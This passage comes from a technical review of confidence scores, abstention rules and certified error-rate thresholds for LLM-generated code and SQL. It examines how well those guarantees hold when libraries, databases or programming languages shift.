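Most results are weaker within a single difficulty level than across all problems, so difficulty accounts for part of the overall result. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation for judged entropy weakened from −0.24 overall to −0.17 on easy problems, −0.11 on medium ones and −0.14 on hard ones. The distance score weakened less and was still useful within nearly every level. Sharma and David's correlations of about −0.5 at each level also suggest that comparing programs' behaviour measures more than difficulty.

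The exception is Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the models, on easy problems. It solved 95% of them, and none of the study's five scores identified its failures better than chance. He and colleagues attribute this to the small number of failures, which makes AUROC unreliable. But if about a third of the 1,055 problems are easy, there were around 16 failures, and the standard error of AUROC would be about 0.07. AUROC dropped from 0.73 on medium problems to 0.48 on easy ones, more than three times that error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A strong model that fails an easy problem may instead tend to misread it the same way every time, as DeepSeek-Coder did with the even digits. He and colleagues don't report how often Claude's programs agreed on those failures, which would settle the question.

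## Guaranteed error rates and what shift does to them

A developer might want a guarantee that, for example, at most 5% of the programs a coding tool shows are wrong. Statisticians have long known how to make such guarantees, and the method applies to code with almost no changes. But the guarantee holds only for tasks that resemble the ones used to set the threshold for showing a program.

### Costs, limits and zero error

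The oldest theory of abstention starts from costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so it is worth giving when

1 − p ≤ c, or p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. C. K. Chow proved in 1970 that no other rule makes fewer errors while abstaining equally often. If an accepted bug takes up five hours of a developer's time and writing the function by hand takes one, then c is 0.2 and the tool should show only programs with at least a 0.8 probability of being right.

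The rule requires the true probability p, which a raw confidence score may not provide. It also requires a number for how bad each kind of mistake is, which can be hard to give. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where neither mistake is easy to quantify. They therefore let the user set a maximum error rate, then search for the highest coverage that stays within it.

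Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener showed in 2010 that zero error is possible if the true labelling rule belongs to a known collection of rules, which is a strong assumption. The system answers only when every rule in the collection that fits the training data gives the same answer. Since the true rule is one of them, every answer is right. The guarantee would hold even if the inputs shifted, as long as the true rule stayed the same, although the system might answer less often.

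Accepting a program when all the sampled programs agree looks similar, but the samples may all be wrong, as in the example of DeepSeek-Coder and the even digits.

### Certifying a threshold with 59 programs

For most systems, the best available promise is statistical. Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance, checks the first 59 programs that pass it, and finds that all of them are correct. If the selective risk is b, the chance of this is

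(1 − b)⁵⁹

At b = 0.05 the probability is 0.048, and at any higher risk it is lower. Certifying a risk below 5% with 95% confidence therefore means that either the risk is below 5% or the developer has had luck that occurs less than one time in 20. The arithmetic is the same as for one program and its tests, except that each trial is now a whole program for a different task.

The developer can also allow some errors. With k errors among n accepted programs, the upper bound on the risk is the value of b that solves

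C(n, 0)(1 − b)ⁿ + C(n, 1) b (1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k) bᵏ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ

where 1 − δ is the confidence. Certifying a risk below 5% takes 93 accepted programs with one error, or 124 with two. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this bound because it is the tightest possible in this setting.

Even a tool with a true risk of 2% will usually fail the test, because the chance that 59 accepted programs in a row are correct is only 30%. A developer who wants a good chance of certifying a risk of at most 5% needs either a tool with a much lower true risk or several hundred checked programs.

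### Searching for a threshold

Developers usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage, which makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose the true risk is 5% at every threshold. A single batch of 59 accepted programs has a 4.8% chance of containing no errors, but with 20 separate batches, the chance that at least one contains no errors is 63%. Real thresholds accept overlapping sets of programs, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

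A simple correction divides δ by N, the number of thresholds tried. The chance that any of the N bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so if each fails with probability δ/N, that chance is at most δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep N small with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds. With 1,000 checked programs, the search tries ten thresholds. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% then requires 104 accepted programs with no errors, instead of 59.

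Geifman and El-Yaniv's bounds seem tighter than this formula allows. With the error limit set at 2% on CIFAR-10, the network got about 68 of 4,240 accepted calibration images wrong, or 1.6%. At their confidence level of 99.9%, with the correction for 13 thresholds, the formula gives a bound of about 2.5%, but they report 1.99%. The error rate on new images was 1.5%, which is within the limit, but the guarantee may be weaker than stated.

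A more general method, learn-then-test, can handle settings that consist of several thresholds. For each candidate setting, it assumes that the risk is above the limit, computes how likely so few errors would then be, and keeps the setting only if this is very unlikely. The developer can again divide δ by the number of settings, or can test them in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. Testing in order needs no division, because a bad setting can be certified only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

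### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes little about the task. Each output has to be either right or wrong, but the number of possible outputs doesn't matter, so the proof covers generated programs as well as class labels. The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated or good at ranking. The guarantee holds even with a useless score, though the system may then have to abstain on everything to meet it.

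The bound holds only if the checked outputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones. Ten attempts at each of six problems don't count as 60 independent draws, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The bound also covers only the errors that the tests catch.

After a shift, the checked programs come from one distribution and the new ones from another, so the proof no longer applies. Suppose a share q of the accepted programs now calls a new library. Then

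selective risk = (1 − q) × risk on familiar code + q × risk on new code

The certificate limits the error rate only on familiar code. If the error rate is 5% on familiar code and 50% on new code, and new code makes up 10% of the total, the overall error rate rises to 9.5%. New tasks may be easier, so the error rate won't necessarily rise, but the old data can't rule out an increase.

### Reweighting the old data

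One way to restore a guarantee is to give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new inputs:

weight of input x = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in the checked data)

Suppose 90% of the checked programs handle data and 10% run websites, with risks of 2% and 20% among the accepted ones. The overall risk is 3.8%. If accepted programs in use are split evenly between the two kinds, each data program gets a weight of 0.56 and each website program a weight of 5, which gives the correct risk for the new mix, 11%. The estimate becomes less precise because the website programs, only 10% of the sample, now carry half the total weight. By the usual formula, 1,000 weighted programs give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

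Reweighting assumes that the developer can estimate the weights, that the old data include every kind of input found in use, and that the chance of an error on a given input hasn't changed. A new version of a library can violate the last two assumptions. If none of the old tasks mention a new function, reweighting can't make up for the missing examples. And if a method is renamed, the program that used to be correct for the same prompt is now wrong.

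If only the mix of known groups changes, setting a separate threshold for each group preserves the guarantee without weights. When every group's risk is at most 10%, the average risk is too, whatever the mix. Salem and colleagues built such a system for multiple-choice questions, with thresholds for subjects and levels of difficulty. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, it had no violations in 500 trials for the two more accurate models, but the share of questions it answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, it often abstained on every question.

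Each group also needs its own data, and a library released last week has none. To certify a 5% risk in five groups at once with 95% overall confidence, a developer needs 90 error-free accepted programs in each group, or 450 in total.

### Selective code generation

Jeong and colleagues applied the binomial bound to generated programs, using the average log-probability of the tokens as the confidence score. They repeatedly split each problem collection at random, set the threshold on 80% of the problems and tested it on the rest. The table gives the results for GPT-4o at 90% confidence. APPS and Mercury are two more collections of Python problems.

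| Problems | Limit on failures | Failures when answering everything | Failures among accepted programs | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |

On APPS, abstaining on two thirds of the problems roughly halved the failure rate.

The failure rate on APPS, 22.4%, is well below the 30% limit because the method leaves two safety margins. It reserves five percentage points because a random set of tests may wrongly classify a program as correct. The binomial bound adds about two more, given the roughly 2,300 accepted calibration problems. Together, these margins account for most of the gap.

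The margins are much larger on HumanEval because the data set is small. GPT-4o's failure rate was already below 30% without any abstention, but with only about 130 calibration problems, the upper bound on that rate is about 35%. The method therefore had to reject most of the problems to guarantee a failure rate below 30%.

Keeping the most confident half of the programs seems to work better on APPS, answering 49.7% of the problems with a failure rate of 29.1%. But the failure rate varied between random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so it probably exceeded 30% in about a quarter of them. A method with a guarantee makes this rare by answering fewer problems.

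Coverage can drop quickly as the limit gets stricter. When it answered every problem, DeepSeek-R1 failed on 23.4% of them. It could answer 78% of the problems with a limit of 25%, 52% with a limit of 20% and 8% with 15%. For CodeLlama-13B, the method found no threshold that met a limit of 30%. In such cases it returns the lowest bound it can prove, so a developer has to check which limit the certificate covers.

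Coverage also depends on which score is used. In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues averaged the log-probability with the share of extra tests the program passed. GPT-3.5's failure rate on MBPP fell from 49.1% to 14.5% with 57.6% of the problems answered. But the extra tests came from running a reference solution, which a developer who needs the program written wouldn't have.

### A lenient definition of correct

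All these failure rates depend on what counts as a failure. At the default α of 0.35, a "correct" program only has to pass 65% of its possible tests. Jeong and colleagues also report that 22.7% of the accepted APPS programs failed at least one test, which is almost the same as the certified failure rate. This similarity doesn't establish that the lenient definition is harmless, because the 22.7% figure uses only as many tests as that definition needs, which can be as few as about ten.

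Larger sets of tests show a bigger difference. Of GPT-4o's programs, 48.3% passed every test, but 57.7% counted as correct at α = 0.3, so about one in six of the "correct" programs failed at least one test. If the same were true of the accepted programs, about 35% of them would contain an error the tests could find, instead of 22.4%. The real figure is probably lower, since programs the model is confident about are likely to be better, but the certificate still doesn't limit how many accepted programs have bugs.

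Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes independent draws from one distribution, which limits its use under shift. They tested GPT-4.1 on four other programming languages but set a new threshold for each. The model answered 51% of the problems in C++, and 22.8% of those answers failed. In Perl it answered 19%, and 20.7% of those failed. When the threshold is reset for each language, a harder language leads to fewer answers instead of a higher error rate. The experiment doesn't show how the C++ threshold would have performed on Perl.

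### Refusing whole tasks

Zhou and colleagues' CodeRefuser uses learn-then-test to decide whether a model should attempt a task. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests for each problem. CodeRefuser discards suspicious tests, groups the programs by their outputs, and refuses the task if no group is large enough. Another version instead refuses if the semantic entropy is too high. The calibration step chooses the thresholds for discarding tests and the threshold for refusing together.

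The risk in this guarantee is different from selective risk. For an accepted task it is H@3, the chance that three attempts are all wrong, and for a refused task it is zero. The average runs over all tasks, so

average risk = coverage × average H@3 among accepted tasks

With a limit of 0.2 and 50% coverage, the average H@3 among accepted tasks can be as high as 0.4. At 20% coverage it can be 1, meaning the model fails every task it accepts. Zhou and colleagues report that a rule based on token probabilities had to refuse more than 80% of MBPP tasks to meet the limit with Qwen2.5-Coder. But any rule that refuses that many tasks meets the limit automatically, so the guarantee does not restrict H@3 among the tasks it accepts. CodeRefuser met the same limit while refusing only 30%, which allows an average H@3 of at most 0.29 among accepted tasks.

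Many programs can be wrong even when H@3 is low. If there is a 20% chance that all three attempts fail, a single attempt can have a 58% chance of failing, since 0.58³ is about 0.2. Learn-then-test limits only the average across tasks, although Zhou and colleagues describe the guarantee as if it held for each one. The model can fail every attempt at some accepted tasks if others are easy.

### Thresholds from one benchmark used on another

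Zhou and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of certified thresholds for code under shift. They set CodeRefuser's thresholds on MBPP, applied them to HumanEval, and found no significant decline in performance. Most tasks' risks stayed below the limit, but refused tasks counted as having zero risk, which makes the limit easier to meet.

Their main measure is precision, the share of refusals that were justified because the task's H@3 was above 0.2. Precision doesn't measure how often the model fails on the tasks it accepts. A rule that refuses only one task, with an H@3 above 0.2, has a precision of 100% even if the model fails on many of the others.

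The published figures allow a rough estimate of the missing quantity. Zhou and colleagues also report F1, here the combination of precision P and recall R, where recall is the share of the tasks deserving refusal that the rule refused. So

R = F1 × P / (2P − F1)

Some baselines refused every task that deserved it and had about the precision of a rule that refuses everything, which gives the share q of tasks that deserve refusal. It is about 36% for DeepSeek-Coder, 18% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 72% for CodeLlama and 32% for WizardCoder. The rule refuses a share qR/P of all tasks, so among the accepted tasks

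share that deserved refusal = q(1 − R) / (1 − qR/P)

The table compares thresholds set on HumanEval itself with thresholds set on MBPP. The last two columns are estimates.

| Model and score | Precision, HumanEval thresholds | Precision, MBPP thresholds | Accepted tasks that deserved refusal, HumanEval thresholds | Same, MBPP thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, group size | 72% | 67% | 18% | 19% |
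| DeepSeek-Coder, entropy | 64% | 71% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, group size | 73% | 41% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, entropy | 47% | 39% | 10% | 8% |
| CodeLlama, group size | 92% | 92% | 21% | 23% |
| CodeLlama, entropy | 92% | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| WizardCoder, group size | 61% | 72% | 14% | 19% |
| WizardCoder, entropy | 63% | 68% | 14% | 20% |

Precision fell most for Qwen2.5-Coder with the group-size score, from 73.33% to 40.63%. Most of the extra refusals were unnecessary, so the developer lost coverage, with little increase in failures among accepted tasks. WizardCoder's precision improved, but its results on accepted tasks got worse because the rule refused fewer tasks overall.

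The serious failure is CodeLlama with the entropy score. Its precision fell only from 92% to 80%, but the share of accepted tasks that should have been refused rose from under a third to about half. CodeLlama is also the only model for which HumanEval was clearly harder than MBPP. About 72% of HumanEval tasks should have been refused, compared with 57% of MBPP tasks. This fits the idea that a threshold is most dangerous when the tasks get harder, but the group-size score stayed reliable for the same model.

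The estimates are rough because they combine averages over three runs on a small benchmark. The shift is also mild, since both benchmarks contain short Python functions that call only well-known libraries. The results therefore can't show how well the thresholds would work on code that calls an unfamiliar library.

### Partial programs instead of refusals

A tool that isn't sure of a whole program can still show the part it is sure of. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, cut uncertain branches out of a program's syntax tree and leave a blank. They keep as many nodes of the tree as possible while holding the total uncertainty of the remaining nodes below a limit:

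sum of −ln(probability of node), over all nodes kept ≤ λ

Removing a node also removes everything below it, and by default the method can cut only one branch. Learn-then-test chooses the largest λ that keeps the risk below its limit.

A partial program counts as a success if at least one way of filling the blank gives a correct program. Xu and colleagues check this during calibration by sampling extra programs, running the tests on them, and looking for a correct one that contains all the kept nodes. Sampling more programs turns up more of the possible correct solutions, so the method can keep more of the code.

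This is a weaker promise than it may seem. A completely blank program always succeeds, because any correct program fills it. So the share of nodes removed matters as much as coverage does for ordinary abstention. At a risk limit of 15%, the method removed up to 24.5% less code on MBPP than the best earlier method, but strict guarantees still removed most of the program:

| Guaranteed share of successes | Measured share | Nodes removed |
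|---|---|---|
| 85.5% | 88.5% | 72% |
| 81% | 82.9% | 51% |
| 72% | 74.1% | 28% |
| 63% | 66.5% | 3% |

These figures come from a version of the method that runs fewer programs by assuming that some confident calibration programs are correct. The more of these assumptions it allows to be wrong, the weaker its guarantee.

A partial program could save a developer work if only one doubtful condition is left blank. If 72% of the function is blank, it is hardly better than a refusal, and the developer could still fill it in wrongly. Xu and colleagues calibrated and tested on random halves of the same benchmark, so there was no shift between the two. After a library change, the remaining code might call a method that no longer exists, and no way of filling in the blank would fix the program.

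### Certified abstention under shift

The most detailed test of certified thresholds under shift is *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort customer messages by topic. It tested two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on nine kinds of shifted input, including new subjects, new proportions of the correct answers, and reworded or reordered options. Three training runs of each model gave 27 tests per rule.

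They certified thresholds for a 10% error rate at 90% confidence, using familiar data and two other tasks that stood in for possible shifts. Without any shift, such a guarantee would allow about three of 27 tests to exceed the 10% error rate.

| Confidence score and threshold | Violations, 0.6B | Answered, 0.6B | Violations, 4B | Answered, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, one threshold for all the data | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
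| Learned score, one threshold for all the data | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Learned score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 | 35% | 2 | 52% |

The learned score combines the top probability with the entropy, the margin and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the top probability did badly because a single threshold doesn't suit both questions with four options and questions with 77. For the last row, they certified one threshold on familiar data and another on the stand-in tasks, then used the stricter of the two. They found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs another test.

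The learned score did well on these nine shifts, but Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data don't cover. On some of the shifted tasks, no threshold would have helped. When the smaller model had to choose among 77 banking topics or 20 financial ones, even the 5% of answers it was most confident in were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

Under a stricter limit of 5%, several rules had no violations because they accepted almost no answers. With 60 to 350 accepted calibration answers, certifying that limit required an observed error rate below about 2% to 3%, and in most runs no threshold achieved that.

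Saeed and colleagues also tried switching to the stricter threshold when a monitor detected a shift. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the share of simulated streams that broke the 10% limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On another task, the switch made violations more common. Distance from the training data, when used alone, was poor at identifying errors (AUROC 0.50 to 0.54), which supports the prediction that good shift detectors need not be good error detectors.

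The remaining option is to collect labelled examples from the new distribution and certify a new threshold. Saeed and colleagues did this with 160 examples per task, after retraining the models on each new task. The smaller model could then answer 45% of the requests that might match none of the options, with 4.5% errors. It still couldn't answer any requests on the 77 banking topics. On the original tasks, its error rate was 11.6%, slightly above the 10% limit.

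For code, each new example needs tests that work with the new version of the library. To certify a 5% error rate again, a developer needs at least 59 accepted programs with such tests, and all 59 have to pass.

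## Generated code under shift

To distinguish a threshold failure from a ranking failure when a model writes whole programs in a changed setting, an experiment needs confidence scores, correctness labels and a threshold chosen before the change. Few experiments have all three. Most work on new problems and new libraries measures only how far accuracy falls.

### SQL queries on new databases

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question such as "Which model saves the most gasoline?" into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The task is useful for testing models under shift because researchers can check each query by running it and can hold out whole databases from training.

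*Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) tested five systems: two sizes of T5 (an older Google model), two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, and GPT-4 with example queries in its prompt. Three of the four test sets had a shift from the training data. One used new databases, one used new query structures, and one had queries longer than any in training. The fourth contained questions about medical records, including some questions the database couldn't answer.

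For most systems, confidence depended on the token the model was least certain about, and for GPT-4 it was the average log-probability. A Gaussian mixture then determined which queries to reject. It models the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for correct queries and one for incorrect ones, and assigns each query to the more likely curve.

| System and test | Error rate, all answers | Wrong queries rejected | Right queries rejected | Coverage | Selective risk |
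|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, new databases | 29% | 82% | 63% | 32% | 17% |
| T5-3B, new structures | 26% | 61% | 45% | 51% | 20% |
| T5-3B, longer queries | 72% | 85% | 60% | 22% | 49% |
| T5-3B, medical | 29% | 92% | 12% | 65% | 4% |
| GPT-4, new databases | 24% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 2% |
| GPT-4, new structures | 14% | 87% | 98% | 3% | 57% |
| GPT-4, longer queries | 34% | 85% | 96% | 8% | 64% |
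| GPT-4, medical | 46% | 79% | 19% | 53% | 18% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published figures. Somov and Tutubalina call one of those figures a false discovery rate, but they subtract it from accuracy. The subtraction makes sense only if the figure is the share of all requests where the rule rejected a correct query, so the table uses that definition.

The reported 80% average cut in risk is the share of wrong queries that the rule rejected. Rejecting 80% of all queries at random would do as well on that measure. On new databases, the rule rejected a larger share of the wrong queries than of the right ones, so its ranking was still more useful than random rejection, but it also rejected most of the right queries.

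GPT-4's poor result on new structures came from the Gaussian mixture rule, not from how the scores ranked the queries. The rule rejected nearly all the right queries and kept some wrong ones, while a simple threshold on the same scores rejected 73% of the wrong queries and only 46% of the right ones, for a selective risk of about 8%. On longer queries, the simple threshold did no better than chance, rejecting 89% of the wrong queries and 93% of the right ones, so the ranking itself probably failed there.

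On the medical questions, the systems were better at catching unanswerable questions than at catching wrong queries for answerable ones. To catch an unanswerable question, a system only has to recognise that the question is unusual, as with images from new classes. The low selective risk on that test therefore overstates how well confidence detects ordinary mistakes. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses separate detectors for the two problems, which seems sensible.

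Somov and Tutubalina fitted their rules on half of the shifted questions and tested them on the other half, so their results can't show what happens to a threshold chosen before the shift.

### A threshold carried to new databases

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) set a confidence threshold on nine databases and tested it on ten others, repeating this for 200 random choices of the nine. Four SQL models each wrote 50 queries per question, and the confidence score was the share of queries in the largest group with the same result. The threshold was meant to keep wrong answers below 10% of all questions, with abstentions not counted as wrong.

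On average, wrong answers made up 8.9% to 11.0% of the questions on the new databases, depending on the model, compared with 9.5% to 10.0% when questions from the same databases appeared on both sides of the split. The threshold seems to have worked almost as well on the new databases.

That is weaker evidence than it looks. With random splits, the hard databases end up in the calibration set about as often as in the test set, so the averages should be near 10% even if single splits are far from it. But a developer sets the threshold only once, and may happen to use the easy databases.

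The labels caused a much bigger problem than the shift. Two queries with different meanings can return the same table from one database, so Liu and colleagues also graded the answers on dozens of extra databases with the same structure. By this stricter grading, the same thresholds let through wrong answers on 11.7% to 20.6% of the questions from new databases. SQL experts also judged two of the models' answers in the version without held-out databases, and found that the thresholds let through wrong answers on 20.0% and 17.2% of the questions.

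The stricter grading also has errors. In the gasoline question, the benchmark's reference query sorts mileage as text instead of numbers, so it returns a Citroën when the right answer is a Mazda. Judging from the experts' audit, about 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query.

### Trained judges of SQL

A developer can also train a second model to judge queries. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, trained four such judges using 800 questions on eight databases. GPT-4o-mini answered 45% of the questions correctly. The judges had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen. When Richardson held out one database at a time, their AUROCs fell to between 0.66 and 0.67.

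Part of that drop may come from a change in averaging. The figures for held-out databases average a separate AUROC for each database, while the others appear to pool all the questions. GPT-4o, which judged the queries without any training, scored 0.77 when pooled and 0.71 when averaged by database, even though it was the same model. If averaging by database lowered the trained judges' scores by as much, the new databases account for only about half of their decline.

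Richardson concludes that judges that work on any database currently have to be large models used without fine-tuning. One of the paper's results fits this poorly, because a judge trained on one benchmark, BIRD, scored 0.713 on another, Spider, where GPT-4o scored 0.712. Ranking on new databases got worse but stayed useful. Richardson didn't test whether a threshold set on earlier databases would still work on new ones.

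Agreement between sampled queries was a poor signal of correctness even without a shift. Grouping queries by their results gave an AUROC of 0.61, much lower than similar methods achieve on ordinary programs, probably because running a query on one database is like testing a function on only one input. Combining the judgements of GPT-4o and Claude gave 0.82, the best result in the study and further evidence for combining different models.

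### Newer problems

LiveCodeBench records when each contest problem came out, so researchers can compare problems from before and after a model's training cutoff. Accuracy often drops on problems released after the cutoff. In *ELABORATION* (2025), GPT-4o solved 51% of the older problems and 39% of the newer ones. For the hardest problems, the figures were 21% and 10%.

More recent models show a smaller drop on a different kind of task. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) splits 1,000 data science tasks by date at June 2024. Across 16 models, pass rates were on average 3.5% lower on the later tasks. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. Only 96 tasks came after the split, so each model's pass rate on them has a standard error of about five points.

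Memorised solutions could make confidence look better than it is. Suppose a model has memorised the solutions to 30 of 100 old problems and gives them its highest confidence. It gets half of the other 70 right, and its confidence ranks those answers with an AUROC of 0.65. Of the 65 right answers, 30 always beat a wrong one and 35 do so 65% of the time, so over all 100 problems

AUROC = (30 × 1 + 35 × 0.65) / 65 = 0.81

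The AUROC on new problems is 0.65. The shift does not explain this poor ranking, because the model was never any better at judging programs it had to work out for itself.

LiveCodeBench has the dates needed to test this, but studies of confidence don't always use them. For example, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses models released after the benchmark's last problems and prioritizes a large, diverse dataset over strict contamination control.

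Comparing results on problems from before and after a model's training cutoff would also need care. *Test of Time* (2025) used a model to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still applied, and the drop in performance after the cutoff disappeared for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Steady performance across the cutoff on reworded problems is therefore poor evidence that a model never saw the originals. Recent problems aren't necessarily unfamiliar either, and *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) warns that they may not be enough to test generalisation.

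### Less common languages

Code with the same confidence score can have very different accuracy in different programming languages. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) measured this for three open models on problems in up to 40 languages, using the average token probability as the score. The table shows the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for Qwen3-Coder, in percentage points (the square root of the published squared error).

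| Correction | Python | C | Lua | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 36 | 34 | 75 |
| One Platt curve for all programs | 23 | 20 | 18 | 50 |
| Multicalibration | 16 | 14 | 18 | 19 |

Before any correction, the model must have assigned high confidence to Rust programs that were mostly wrong. A single Platt curve still left a 50-point gap between confidence and accuracy on Rust, because most of the programs it was fitted on were in other languages.

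Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group, not just on average. The groups here are languages, levels of complexity and lengths of code, and they can overlap. The version in the table repeatedly finds the group and confidence range with the largest error and fits a new curve to it. It stops when the Brier score on held-out problems no longer improves.

On the benchmark with 40 languages, Qwen3-Coder's skill score rose from −0.24 with no correction to 0.16 with Platt scaling and 0.32 with multicalibration. Of the three kinds of group, language helped most and complexity least.

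On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b's skill score also rose sharply, from 0.19 with Platt scaling to 0.76 with multicalibration. This gain is less impressive because most of the model's failures there were answers from which no code could be extracted. A correction that uses the length of the code can spot those easily, but a developer can too.

If multicalibration lowers the scores of all Rust programs, many correct Python programs move above incorrect Rust ones. This barely helps a developer who works only in Rust decide which programs to trust. The gap between languages is mainly a threshold failure for that developer, but a ranking failure for a tool that handles many languages.

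The experiment used different problems for fitting and testing, but every language appeared in both. It therefore can't show how well the method would work on a language with no checked programs, which would leave no data for fitting a correction.

### Detectors moved to another benchmark or language

Campos and colleagues (2026) tested trained predictors on languages and benchmarks other than the ones they were trained on. They used two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has contest problems, and BigCodeBench has practical tasks that call libraries. The table gives the AUROC for telling right programs from wrong ones. "Confidence" is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when judging whether its own program is right, and the probes predict correctness from the model's activations.

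| Model and test | Confidence | Probe trained on the same kind | Probe trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, three languages | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b, three languages | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b, BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

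The ranking score of a probe trained on Qwen's LiveCodeBench programs falls from 0.84 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench. Nearly all of this drop comes from BigCodeBench programs being harder to judge, since a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reaches only 0.69. When a probe trained on BigCodeBench is moved to LiveCodeBench, the move itself does lower its score, which ends up well below that of plain confidence.

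Campos and colleagues recommend confidence as a strong baseline because its performance barely drops when the language changes. Their method left little room for a drop. Confidence uses training data only to set one temperature, so it has little that could stop working in a new language, and both of the averages they compare cover the same three languages. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence is reliable in an unfamiliar language.

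Much of the probes' signal reflects whether the problem is hard for the model. For Qwen, a probe that read the activations before the model had written any code scored 0.89, the same as one that read the finished program. This helps explain why the probes still worked to some extent in another language, and why they were so poor at choosing between attempts at the same problem.

A harder task is to predict whether the model's "Yes" or "No" about a program is right. For both models, probes trained to do this on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.48 on BigCodeBench, which is no better than chance (0.5).

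In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations along which right programs score higher than wrong ones. They then used it to pick the right program out of four attempts, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

How well the direction transferred depended on the benchmark. Directions fitted on MBPP+ picked the right HumanEval program 60% of the time for Mistral, 79% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 71% for OpenCoder, compared with 65%, 69% and 65% for directions fitted on HumanEval itself. The shift therefore lowered accuracy only for Mistral, by five points. On BigCodeBench, the method that worked best without a shift fell from 71–75% to 36–41% for Mistral, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. HumanEval and MBPP+ consist of short functions in basic Python, while BigCodeBench uses many library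 calls.

Mistral did better, though still not well, when the prompt mentioned correctness explicitly. With that prompt, its direction from MBPP+ picked the right BigCodeBench program 60% of the time. But the best prompt varied by model and benchmark, and a developer would need checked programs from the new setting to find it.

Probes for security flaws show a similar weakness. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) trained a probe on four types of security flaw and tested it on others. The probe scored a vulnerable function as more dangerous than its repaired version 61% to 67% of the time. That ranking is usable, but the probe doesn't yet have a calibrated threshold for raising an alarm.

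### Changed libraries

Evidence is most limited for code that uses a library that has just changed. Several benchmarks test whether models can write code for a particular library version, but they grade the code and aren't designed to test the model's confidence in it.

- *LibEvoBench* (2026) tracks when each function in a library existed and what arguments it took. Models have to fill in a missing call or recall a function's arguments for a given version.
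- *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, which runs programs under an old and a new version of the same library.
- *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) describes a library's changes in the prompt and runs the resulting code in the exact version that introduced them.
- *Generative Compilation* (2026) includes UpdatedAPI, a set of 30 Rust projects that need functions changed after the model's cutoff.
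- *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) compares a strict pass rate, which accepts only current functions, with a lenient one that also accepts deprecated functions, meaning ones that still work but are due for removal.

In the last of these, the best customised model passed 26.8% of the tasks under the strict rule and 31.7% under the lenient one. About 15% of the programs that ran correctly therefore relied on a deprecated function. A confidence score can't be accurate for such a program under both rules, because the program passes one and fails the other. The program may also stop working at the next release.

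The closest experiment on confidence, by Shi and colleagues, measured whether detectors recognised changed interfaces, not whether they caught the wrong programs.

Sampling several programs might not help much here, because they could easily share the same mistake. If a library renames a method and the model has only seen the old name, every sample may call the old name and crash in the same way. The developer would at least notice the crash. If the method keeps its name but returns something different, all the programs could run without crashing and agree on the wrong answer.

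### The missing experiment

No experiment described here set a threshold on familiar code for a model that writes whole programs, then measured the errors that got past it as a library became less like the training data. Liu and colleagues came closest, working with databases. Zhou and colleagues moved from MBPP to HumanEval, which was only a mild shift.

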